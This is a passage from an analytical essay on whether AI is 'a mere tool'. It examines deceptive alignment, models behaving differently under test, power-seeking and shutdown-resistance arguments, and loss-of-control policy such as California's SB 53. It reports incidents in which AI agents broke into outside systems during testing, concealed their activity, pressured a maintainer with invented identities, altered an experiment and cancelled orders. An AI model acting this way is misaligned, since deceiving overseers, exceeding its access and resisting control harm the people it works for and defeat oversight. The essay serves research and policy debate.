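The calculation assumes that the robot would behave the same way on errand 101. A robot that obeyed the law only under supervision would pass all 100 trials, and 1,000 more as well. Trials can also miss something in a robot that isn't scheming. Stealing a box of paperclips gains it only a minute or two. A robot with a company's bank account and access to its suppliers' computers has options that no errand offered, so its record on errands is weak evidence of how it would use them. In the simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro often remarked that the situation might be a test. A system has to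 recognise a test before it can behave differently in it, but recognising one doesn't prove that the system behaves differently.

The incidents of 2026 also fit the errand story badly because of the stage at which they happened. In a September 2025 guide to their essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that risks arise when organisations deploy AI, not when they develop it. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, when mistakes should do little harm, and the incidents at Anthropic and AISI also happened in tests. A defender can fairly answer that a test with a route to the internet is effectively a deployment. But developers must then treat their own experiments with the caution that Narayanan and Kapoor expect around consequential uses.

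The robot's owner also reacts faster than OpenAI, which missed several warning signs and paused training only after the break-in. Organisations do shut down and redesign systems that misbehave, but OpenAI did not act until there was a public accident.

Some critics add that institutions have already given AI consequential work, most obviously in the American armed forces. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and needs a study of its own. The forecast therefore doesn't cover one of the settings where a failure would be most dangerous.

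### Deception as an engineering problem

A system that hid its behaviour during trials would defeat a gradual approach, so Narayanan and Kapoor need a separate answer to deception. The version that worries people most is deceptive alignment, in which a system appears aligned until it has enough power to act as it likes. They accept that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour. They still call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, which developers should address before and after release.

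People who make this forecast think developers have several advantages. Developers can examine the inside of a model, while someone trying to catch a dishonest employee can't look inside the employee's mind. They can also use AI to detect deception, so progress in AI helps detection as well as deception. And protections outside the model remain in place if detection fails.

The investigations of 2026 partly support this. Anthropic replayed its incidents to learn why they happened, as an engineer would. But the company had first trusted its models' written explanations and drawn a conclusion that it later withdrew. At Hugging Face, some agents explored ways to alter or conceal their activity, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*.

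"Engineering problem" seems to me the right description of the work, but the confidence in that sentence depends on the word "mere", which leaves out a difficulty most engineers don't face. Training changes a model in whatever way gets it to pass, whereas a steel beam doesn't change in response to the inspector's methods.

Suppose that ten of a developer's 100 candidate models are deceptive, and that its detector catches nine of them and flags no honest ones. If the developer discards those nine, one of the remaining 91 models is deceptive, or about 1%. If it retrains the nine until they pass the detector, three might become honest while six learn to hide their deception better. All 100 models would then pass, and seven of them would be deceptive. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how retraining against a detector can make its results less informative without making the models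 much safer. Developers can reduce the problem by keeping some detectors out of training. Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires, is a better safeguard because it limits the agent's reach whether or not the agent is honest.

### Two predictions about human ability

Narayanan and Kapoor are confident that people will keep control of AI partly because they doubt that AI will be meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them. If they are right, an AI system will rarely be able to outwit the people overseeing it. They consider superhuman persuasion especially important because an AI that had it could talk its overseers into removing its restrictions.

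They made the claim testable with two predictions. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They also predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They argue that machines have an advantage at chess because it depends on fast calculation, while events in the world involve a lot of chance, and good human forecasters are already close to the best that anyone could do.

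A common way to score forecasts is to square the gap between the forecast and the result, so that lower scores are better. If an election candidate truly has an 80% chance of winning, a forecaster who says 80% will score 0.16 on average, and nobody can expect to do better. Narayanan and Kapoor call this unavoidable part "irreducible error". A human team that says 90% will score 0.17 on average. An AI system that says 80% would beat the team because it is better calibrated, without knowing anything more about the election. Narayanan and Kapoor say they aren't sure how much to allow for such minor human weaknesses.

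AI forecasters have improved quickly. By the summer of 2025, an entry from the startup Mantic had finished eighth in the Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute has found that language models forecast better than the median member of the public but trail superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, by about 20%. It projects that the models will catch up by mid-2027 if the trend continues.

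Even an outright AI win in the Metaculus Cup would not settle the question. The prediction concerns geopolitical events and teams of trained people with tools, while the Cup mixes topics and attracts many individuals. With only a few dozen questions, luck also matters a lot. The human forecasters can also use AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide that advances in AI will often improve human abilities as well. Critics object that this makes the prediction hard to disprove, because each improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the people it competes with. A fair test would need rules, set in advance, about which tools the humans may use.

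The evidence on persuasion looks worse for the forecast that people will keep control. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The human persuaders were trained, so the comparison is fair in that respect.

But Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected, in 2025, to an earlier experiment in which AI tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity. They pointed out that people often give to charity voluntarily, so success there is weak evidence that AI could get someone to do something dangerous. The same objection applies to donations to a canvasser. A better test would measure how often AI can persuade people to do something against their interests that they had firmly said beforehand they didn't want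 to do, such as handing over a work password, though researchers could only run it with mild stakes. The nearest real case involves only one person, the volunteer maintainer who refused Mythos 5's malicious code despite pressure from its invented identities.

Neither prediction has failed as worded, but both were bolder in April 2025 than their narrow wording now suggests, because the general idea behind them was that human experts are already near the limit. Achieving nearly three times a professional's effectiveness suggests that, at least in fundraising, experts were not near it.

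### What would change the authors' minds

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that such disputes are hard to settle because rival worldviews can "each seem tautological" to the people who hold them. In their own worldview, a long chain of causes runs from better AI to effects on society, which gives people many chances to intervene. That seems obvious to readers who share it, but readers who expect superintelligence find their own view just as obvious.

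Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an exchange with Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly reaches superintelligence. Alexander argued that evolution had no reason to make humans the best possible forecasters. They replied that they were never referring to the limits of the human brain, because they count tools and training as part of human ability. They also decline to describe the world of 2035 or 2045, since they think such scenarios make sense only within the rival worldview. They add that if they are wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong.

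All this makes their forecast harder to test than it appears. If a claim seems true by definition to its supporters, they can keep believing it after almost any event, and many people find this fault in Andreessen's claim that software has no goals. Narayanan and Kapoor are in a better position than he is because they name developments that would worry them. They concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself recursively. Their list of main essays, *at a glance*, includes one from August 2026 titled "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", so they are still watching for that development.

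They have also changed their position on control. In the 2025 guide they wrote that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthroughs. A year later, after the break-ins, AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* said that controlling AI agents "is not a solved problem". They still believe that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But they now say that controlling more capable agents will require enough investment in research on new methods, in turning existing methods into usable tools, and in getting organisations to adopt those tools.

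According to the same essay, many people in AI safety see the incidents as a crisis for alignment, while many security practitioners see them as plain negligence. Narayanan and Kapoor fall between the two groups. They agree with the security practitioners about OpenAI's precautions but reject the idea that 30-year-old methods are enough. They describe themselves as cautiously optimistic.

The revised forecast is easier to defend, since many worried researchers would also accept that "people will keep control if they invest enough in it". The remaining disagreement is about how much investment is enough and whether companies will make it in time, and calling AI a tool doesn't settle either question.

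### What makes a risk speculative

When Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative, they mean that we don't yet know whether the risk is real, and that further evidence could tell us. The asteroid YR4 involved the same kind of uncertainty. In early 2025, astronomers estimated that it had about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. It was already on its course, so unless someone intervened, the real chance was either zero or 100%. The 2% reflected what the astronomers didn't yet know, and further observations settled the question.

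Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if the true risk may be zero and research could find that out. An asteroid strike can be a speculative risk, because further telescope observations could rule it out. Nuclear war is different, because an analyst's estimate of a 10% chance in the next decade mostly reflects decisions that nobody has made yet. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, because the paperclip-maximizer scenario depends on assumptions about AI systems that researchers can investigate.

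Critics reply that the risk from AI belongs with nuclear war, since the outcome depends on countless future choices about how to build, sell and guard AI. Both sides are partly right. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the kind of AI companies are building can develop catastrophic aims and, if it can, a 10% chance that people's choices allow a catastrophe. The overall risk is 2%, the same as the early estimate for YR4. Research could settle the first question and leave the risk at either zero or 10%, but it couldn't settle the second. Narayanan and Kapoor would distrust these figures, because they think nobody has a sound basis for estimating such probabilities, but both kinds of uncertainty would remain whatever the figures were.

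A speculative risk can therefore still be large, and it may also be urgent. The astronomers had seven years to take measurements, and the asteroid didn't change during that time. AI researchers study systems that companies replace every few months, so a reassuring result about one model may not hold for its successor.

### Would a misaligned agent seek power?

Several philosophers have examined the assumptions that Narayanan and Kapoor call unproven. The most important assumption is instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will pursue them. Power is the usual example. An agent that wants to cure cancer and one that wants to make paperclips would both do better with more money and computers, and neither could succeed if someone switched it off.

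The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people who fear a catastrophe slide between three claims:

1. Power would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power.
3. A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

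Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. So the first claim can be true of an agent without implying the second or third, and only the third supports the prediction of a catastrophe.

A common argument for the third claim is that developers will release misaligned agents. Thorstad accepts that they probably will, but notes that misalignment can be trivial. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. The argument requires agents that care far too little about humanity losing control, or that value some other goal so much that it outweighs everything else. He grants that training goes wrong in smaller ways. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, put a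 bucket over its head. But he thinks such examples come from very simple systems and fall far short of the scale the argument requires.

In a thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a superintelligent system ordered to cure cancer soon gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments. Thorstad also asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, and the model refused and explained why it would be wrong. That is weak evidence about what an agent would do, since Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real systems even though it could usually recognise them as real when asked. The incidents do less to weaken Thorstad's point about scale, because the agents at Hugging Face were mostly trying to beat a scoring program.

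Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents will seek power. The best-known theorems, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, use a counting argument. As a simplified example, suppose an agent can either let people shut it down or stay on and choose one of 99 activities. If we assign values to these 100 outcomes at random, shutdown will have the highest value only one time in 100. Staying on keeps more options open, so most possible agents would resist shutdown.

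Thorstad objects that this result is about avoiding shutdown, which is far from taking over the world. He also shows that the same counting can give the opposite result. If the single shutdown state is replaced with a "Dreamland", which an agent can never leave and which offers 9,900 harmless ways to count sheep, the same reasoning implies that about 99% of agents would choose Dreamland. If that is right, the danger has an easy solution. If it is wrong, because a clever agent would see that all the ways of counting sheep are much the same, then counting options is a poor way to predict what agents will do.

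Thorstad's last objection is that nobody draws an agent's values at random. He would rather help an old lady cross the street than rob her, and swapping those two values would make him a robber. He could do many worse things to her, but their number doesn't make him more likely to do any of them, because his upbringing shaped his values. He expects training to do something similar for an intelligent AI system, even if the training is far from perfect, though many people who worry about misalignment doubt that it will.

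In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) responded to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper and defended part of the idea. He treats power as the range of outcomes, and of probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one position lets an agent do everything another does and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the agent's range in every direction, almost any agent will choose it and will even accept some risk to get it. This argument applies fairly well to staying switched on and gathering free information.

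Most real choices involve trade-offs, however, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank them all in a way that predicts what agents will choose. His proof uses a case like this one, with ten possible outcomes. An agent can either rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise the chance of one outcome to 25%, leaving the others at about 8% each. The table shows the chance that the agent gets something it likes.

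| Choice | An agent that likes nine of the ten outcomes | An agent that likes only one |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 100% | 11% |
| Raise one outcome to 25% | 92% | 25% |

An agent should rule out the bad outcome if it is easy to please, and raise the chance of the good one if it is hard to please. Neither choice gives more power in general, so we can't predict what the agent will do without knowing something about its goals.

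Tarsney thinks predictions based on instrumental convergence become much better when an agent has a real chance of near-absolute power, meaning that it could bring about almost any outcome it liked with near certainty. Most agents would then find power tempting, unless their prospects were already very good or they stood to lose a great deal by trying. In a crowded world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything like that, instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting how AI agents will behave.

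Tarsney and Thorstad disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Tarsney doesn't defend the whole argument for catastrophe, and he says it is unclear whether aligning AI agents will be hard. Thorstad doesn't claim to have shown that agents won't seek power. Both leave open what goals training will produce, and we can't learn that from any theorem about randomly chosen goals.

Tarsney's condition gives another reason for Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal to limit the power of AI systems. Limits on access would contain an agent that wanted control, and would also make seeking control less worthwhile for it. If companies instead gave one family of agents access to enough servers, money and robots, they would create the situation in which Tarsney expects the pursuit of power to be most predictable.

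## What the tool view recommends in law and policy

Governments can regulate how people use AI, how companies build it, or both. People who call AI a tool usually want them to regulate use. They argue that if harm comes from what people do with AI, the law should punish those who misuse it and make misuse harder. Governments already punish arsonists and require fire doors without making match factories prove that no customer will start a fire. Rules on building AI, they say, would burden every developer, including the great majority who mean no harm.

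This is a reasonable approach to misuse. It works for misalignment only if rules about use also cover harm that no user intended.

### Punishing and blocking harmful uses

Andreessen would fight misuse with existing criminal law and with AI used for defence. Criminal law suits the South Korean bank hackers, who meant to break in. It suits the Hugging Face case badly, because hacking offences generally require intent to get in without permission, and nobody at OpenAI had that intent. Hugging Face would probably have to sue for negligence instead. Defensive AI works better here, because a company that uses AI to find and fix the holes in its own servers is safer from both criminal gangs and other companies' tests that get out of control.

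It is also unclear whether a company's tests of its own model count as use. If they do, rules on use apply in the laboratory too and differ little from rules on development. If they don't, the rules would not have covered the break-ins at Hugging Face and at the three organisations that Anthropic's models attacked.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a similar policy for a different reason in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They approve of regulators' emphasis on use over development, with exceptions such as transparency requirements. Since a model can't tell whether an email it is asked to write is for marketing or phishing, they argue, training it to refuse suspicious requests will either block legitimate users or miss criminals. They would put the main defences "downstream" of the model, such as filters that scan incoming email, browsers that block malicious websites,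 and security training for staff. They would also control purchases of dangerous materials and equipment to protect against bioweapons.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that rules on use have their own difficulties. A law might label all AI in hiring or insurance "high-risk", but hiring software includes both programs that reject applicants and programs that only turn scanned CVs into text. The risks differ more between these tasks than between whole industries.

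### Which misaligned agents downstream defences would stop

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that the primary defence against misalignment also lies downstream of the model. In their view, the stronger infrastructure and better cybersecurity that protect against criminals will protect against misaligned AI too.

This is right about agents that attack outsiders. An agent's attack fails if the server lacks the weakness it needs, whatever the agent's reasons. The volunteer who refused Mythos 5's malicious code was a downstream defence, and open-source projects review code mainly because people sometimes submit bad code.

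The claim is much weaker when an agent does harm with access that someone gave it. The shop's agent cancelled 50 orders through the shop's own order system, so no firewall or email filter would have prevented it. In the simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro altered an experiment it was supposed to run. An agent that slowly skews a company's hiring doesn't have to break into anything either.

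Suppose a bank has three independent defences that each stop 90% of attacks. Only one outside attack in 1,000 gets past all three. But if the bank runs its own agent with a staff login, the agent may already be past two of the defences, in which case one in ten of its harmful actions gets through.

Narayanan and Kapoor's other proposals, such as auditing and least privilege, would help with agents like these. But the company running the agent has to adopt those controls, whereas potential victims can set up their own defences against misuse. Protection against misalignment therefore depends much more on the conduct of the companies that build and run the agents, and a policy aimed only at criminal users would not regulate that conduct.

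Downstream defences may also fail against an extremely capable system. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that society has more influence over misuse than over a sudden takeover by AI. Laws, monitoring and limits on access to materials can prevent misuse, but a system powerful enough to disempower humanity would by assumption get past them. Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute this assumption, since they expect people to keep any system from gaining that much power.

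### Resilience and the case against nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, the capacity to deal with harm. They draw on a scheme by Marchant and Stevens that has four approaches to new technology. Risk analysis and precaution come before the harm, and liability and resilience mostly come after it. They think the risks of AI are too hard to establish in advance for the early approaches to work well, and that liability suffers from uncertainty about what caused a harm. Resilience includes preparing early, so that a shock does less damage when it comes. They divide the measures into four groups:

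- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets;
- building the capacity to respond, for example through research funding, technical experts in government and transparency requirements for developers;
- measures that help however AI turns out, such as early-warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers;
- measures that help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control, such as open releases of models and more competition.

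They hope people with very different views of AI can agree on all their recommendations except open releases and competition. They would still pursue those two, but cautiously, and they want governments to be ready to change course. This candor is useful because it shows which recommendations depend on their forecast that people will keep control.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject nonproliferation, which means limiting how many people and organisations can obtain powerful AI, for example through export controls, licences for developers and bans on open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, that costs keep falling, and that criminals can ignore licensing rules. Nonproliferation would also leave many products dependent on a few models, so one flaw could affect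 them all, much as worms spread among computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

The argument from falling costs is strongest for abilities that are a few years old. According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, training a leading model already cost around $100 million in 2024, which few organisations can afford. A rule for the few companies with the newest models would therefore be easier to enforce than a rule for everyone, at least until costs fell. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that governments and wealthy companies can easily afford such sums, so a lasting limit would need unprecedented international cooperation. None of these arguments requires AI to be a tool, so they would still apply if everyone agreed that agents can turn against their users.

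### Thierer's exception for catastrophes

Many advocates of light regulation accept advance controls for certain extreme harms. This exception is clearest in the work of Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank. He defends "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be free to build things without prior approval. But he says in R Street's *Weekend Interview* that there are better grounds for precaution when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic".

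In his earlier study, Thierer gives nearly the same list, but joins the conditions with "or" and adds direct threats to life and limb. A reactor meltdown, which is tangible and catastrophic but not highly probable, would meet the version with "or" but not the one with "and". Read literally, the version with "or" covers almost any harm, since even a minor injury is tangible and immediate. Thierer calls precaution "most justifiable" in such cases, so he probably means that the grounds for it get stronger as a harm meets more of the conditions.

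Someone who applied any version of this test to misalignment while assuming that a tool cannot act against its users would have decided in advance whether most of the test's conditions are met.

If we assume AI is a mere tool, misalignment can never be "highly probable", because its probability is zero and no number of incidents can raise it. Even without that assumption, "highly probable" is a demanding test. Many people who worry about catastrophic misalignment consider it unlikely but worth guarding against, as most people do with reactor meltdowns.

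"Tangible" can describe a harm or its cause. Software is intangible, but it can do physical damage. Thierer's own study discusses Stuxnet, a computer virus that disabled Iranian equipment for enriching uranium. But people who assume that every harm needs a malicious or careless user will see a story about AI doing damage without one as science fiction, and they won't call the damage tangible.

"Immediate" is hard to judge for any new technology. On the assumption that a tool does nothing until someone picks it up, a model in a laboratory poses no immediate danger, yet OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing. Even without that assumption, the immediacy test is weak because waiting until a danger is immediate leaves little time for precaution, especially with systems that might behave well until they have more power.

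The assumption affects the term "irreversible" most. People can put a tool down, so any harm it does should stop when they do. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as extremely costly or impossible to reverse. Each side can therefore settle by definition whether loss of control is reversible. In practice, that depends on whether operators could find and delete every copy of an escaped system, and how much damage it could do before they did.

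A tool can still cause a catastrophe if a person intends one, as in bioterrorism. Misalignment can cause one only if an agent can reach something important, such as a power grid, without anyone directing it there. If AI is assumed to be a mere tool, nobody needs to check what the agent can reach.

Thierer does not reason this way himself. It is the interviewer who contrasts harmful technologies such as weaponised robots with "tools that simply introduce new risks". A reader who classed AI as one of those tools because of that sentence would have assumed the answer before applying the test.

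### What Thierer's argument rests on

Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, applied the exception to lethal autonomous weapons. He wrote that everyone would agree their risks are "tangible, irreversible and catastrophic", and that avoiding them may require some precautionary regulation. He did not call the risks highly probable or immediate, so in practice he accepted precaution for a harm that met three of his five conditions.

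He was much more doubtful about controls on superintelligence, which he called a "far more open-ended and ambitious challenge". Drones and armed robots are physical objects that governments can track. To slow the development of very general AI, governments would have to regulate computing power and code, which have many legitimate uses.

Much of the study is about why countries would not cooperate. Russia said it would not comply with a ban on killer robots, and the United States preferred a code of conduct. More than 30 countries refused to sign the 1997 treaty banning land mines. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly developed them on a massive scale. Thierer also considers the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposals, which include worldwide surveillance to catch people who develop dangerous technologies. He replies that such surveillance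 could lead to a global totalitarian state. He prefers continual communication between governments, like the Cold War link between Washington and Moscow, and voluntary standards from professional bodies.

The study therefore relies on the drawbacks and impracticality of control, not on the tool view. Thierer lists "runaway/unaligned AI" among analysts' worries and never argues that it is impossible. Someone who thinks misalignment is a serious danger could accept most of what he says about treaties.

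But the difficulty of controlling superintelligence globally is no evidence that it is safe. Thierer's objections apply mainly to worldwide bans and surveillance, and much less to a state law that requires companies to report what goes wrong. In the study he recommends giving whistleblower procedures and know-your-customer rules "a greater chance". He is more critical of state laws in the R Street Institute interview, where he complains that 820 AI bills are pending in the United States.

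### Laws that name loss of control

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in 2025. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), the legislature was concerned about catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions" and gave hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples.

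An analysis by the California State Assembly (2025) sets out the definition of a catastrophic risk. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must concern a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
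- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade "the control of its frontier developer or user".

Weapons help is mainly a misuse risk, since a person has to want the weapon. The wording on evading control does not mention a cause, so it would cover a misaligned system, a system with a faulty update, and one that somebody had told to escape. A court also does not have to decide whether software can have goals, although the California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines an AI model as working towards "explicit or implicit objectives".

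The definition also covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, and a policy that regulated only use would leave out development and storage. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, developers must publish a framework with their capability thresholds and precautions, review it every year, report on each new model, and share their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The last duty covers internal use, the setting in which the Hugging Face attack began.

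Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Such incidents include loss of control that results in injury or major property damage, and a model "deliberately evading developer safeguards". The quoted phrase comes from the Forum's summary, and the word "deliberately" could revive the old argument about whether software does anything on purpose.

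The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It lists loss of control with weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. It describes loss of control as people losing the ability to direct, change or shut down a model, and treats misalignment as one possible source.

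Both texts therefore focus on whether humans lose control, regardless of who or what is responsible. But the California definition requires a single incident, so it would not cover a gradual loss of control as people come to rely on AI.

SB 53 is mostly a disclosure law. It does not require developers to get a licence, and its transparency, incident-reporting and whistleblower provisions closely resemble measures that Narayanan and Kapoor support however AI develops. Lawmakers can recognise loss of control as a risk without adopting the drastic rules that opponents of regulation fear.

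### The cost of being wrong

Governments that treat catastrophic misalignment as impossible may have no rules, inspectors or warnings in place if it turns out to be real, while those that treat it as likely may do serious harm trying to prevent it if it turns out not to be.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn about this second mistake in detail. Defending against a superintelligence, they write, means concentrating power and putting AI under central control. But they worry most about people using AI for their own ends, including governments and large companies, and concentrated power makes that danger worse. If only a few companies could build advanced models, only their employees would have the access needed to study the models' safety properly. Companies might also give models more personal data and more authority so that the models could identify dangerous users. This would increase the power of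 AI systems, they point out, which the restrictions were supposed to prevent.

They also object on principle that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a strong objection to licensing, but it applies in both directions, because people who live with the consequences of a dangerous system may also reasonably reject its developer's belief that it is safe.

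Thierer emphasises the benefits that people lose when excessive precaution blocks new technology. He argues that such precaution all but ended nuclear power, and that blocking technology that would have protected people can create existential risks.

Even successful alignment could be dangerous. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung imagine AI that surpasses people at virtually every intellectual task. Such AI may take control from humanity if it is misaligned, but if it is aligned with its operators, they gain enormous power over everyone else. They could use it, for instance, to seize a government or to manipulate people into accepting them as leaders.

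In principle, alignment need not make misuse easier, because AI could be aligned with everyone's interests. But the paper argues that the techniques companies actually use probably make misuse easier. Training with human feedback makes a model more helpful, including to someone planning an attack. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but a small amount of further training can undo this. Whoever controls a model can also use alignment techniques to give it new aims. The paper calls these conclusions speculative and examines only a few techniques.

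The tool view may face a trade-off. The more reliably an AI system does what its user directs, the more useful it is to a user with bad intentions. A system that resists misuse must sometimes refuse its user, which makes it less of a tool in the control sense. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that less agentic systems may pose less risk of misalignment but more risk of misuse, because a system without aims of its own cannot set out to resist misuse. They look for measures that reduce both risks, such as less racing between developers, independent assessments before release and clear liability.

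Narayanan and Kapoor reject using expected costs to decide on policies such as licensing, partly because forecasters' estimates of AI risk often differ by factors of ten or more. Suppose licensing would cost $50 billion in lost benefits and would halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. If the disaster has a 1% chance of happening, licensing saves $50 billion on average, which equals its cost. At 0.1% it saves only $5 billion, and at 10% it saves $500 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor instead recommend policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if their main assumptions prove wrong.

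| Measure | If catastrophic misalignment is not a real danger | If it is |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and whistleblower protection | Some paperwork, and better knowledge of ordinary failures | Earlier warning |
| Licences to build powerful models | Less competition, and more power for licence holders | Fewer developers to supervise, and perhaps more time |
| Open release of powerful models | More competition, and better-equipped defenders | No way to recall a dangerous model |

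Incident reporting does reasonably well whether or not the tool view is right. Licensing and open release are both gambles, but licensing is easier to undo. Lawmakers can repeal a licensing law, although the companies that benefit will probably lobby to keep it, and Thierer already accuses AI companies of using regulation as a "moat" against competitors. An open release can't be reversed once thousands of people have downloaded the model, so Narayanan and Kapoor, who favour open releases for now, have good reason to say in advance what evidence would change their minds.
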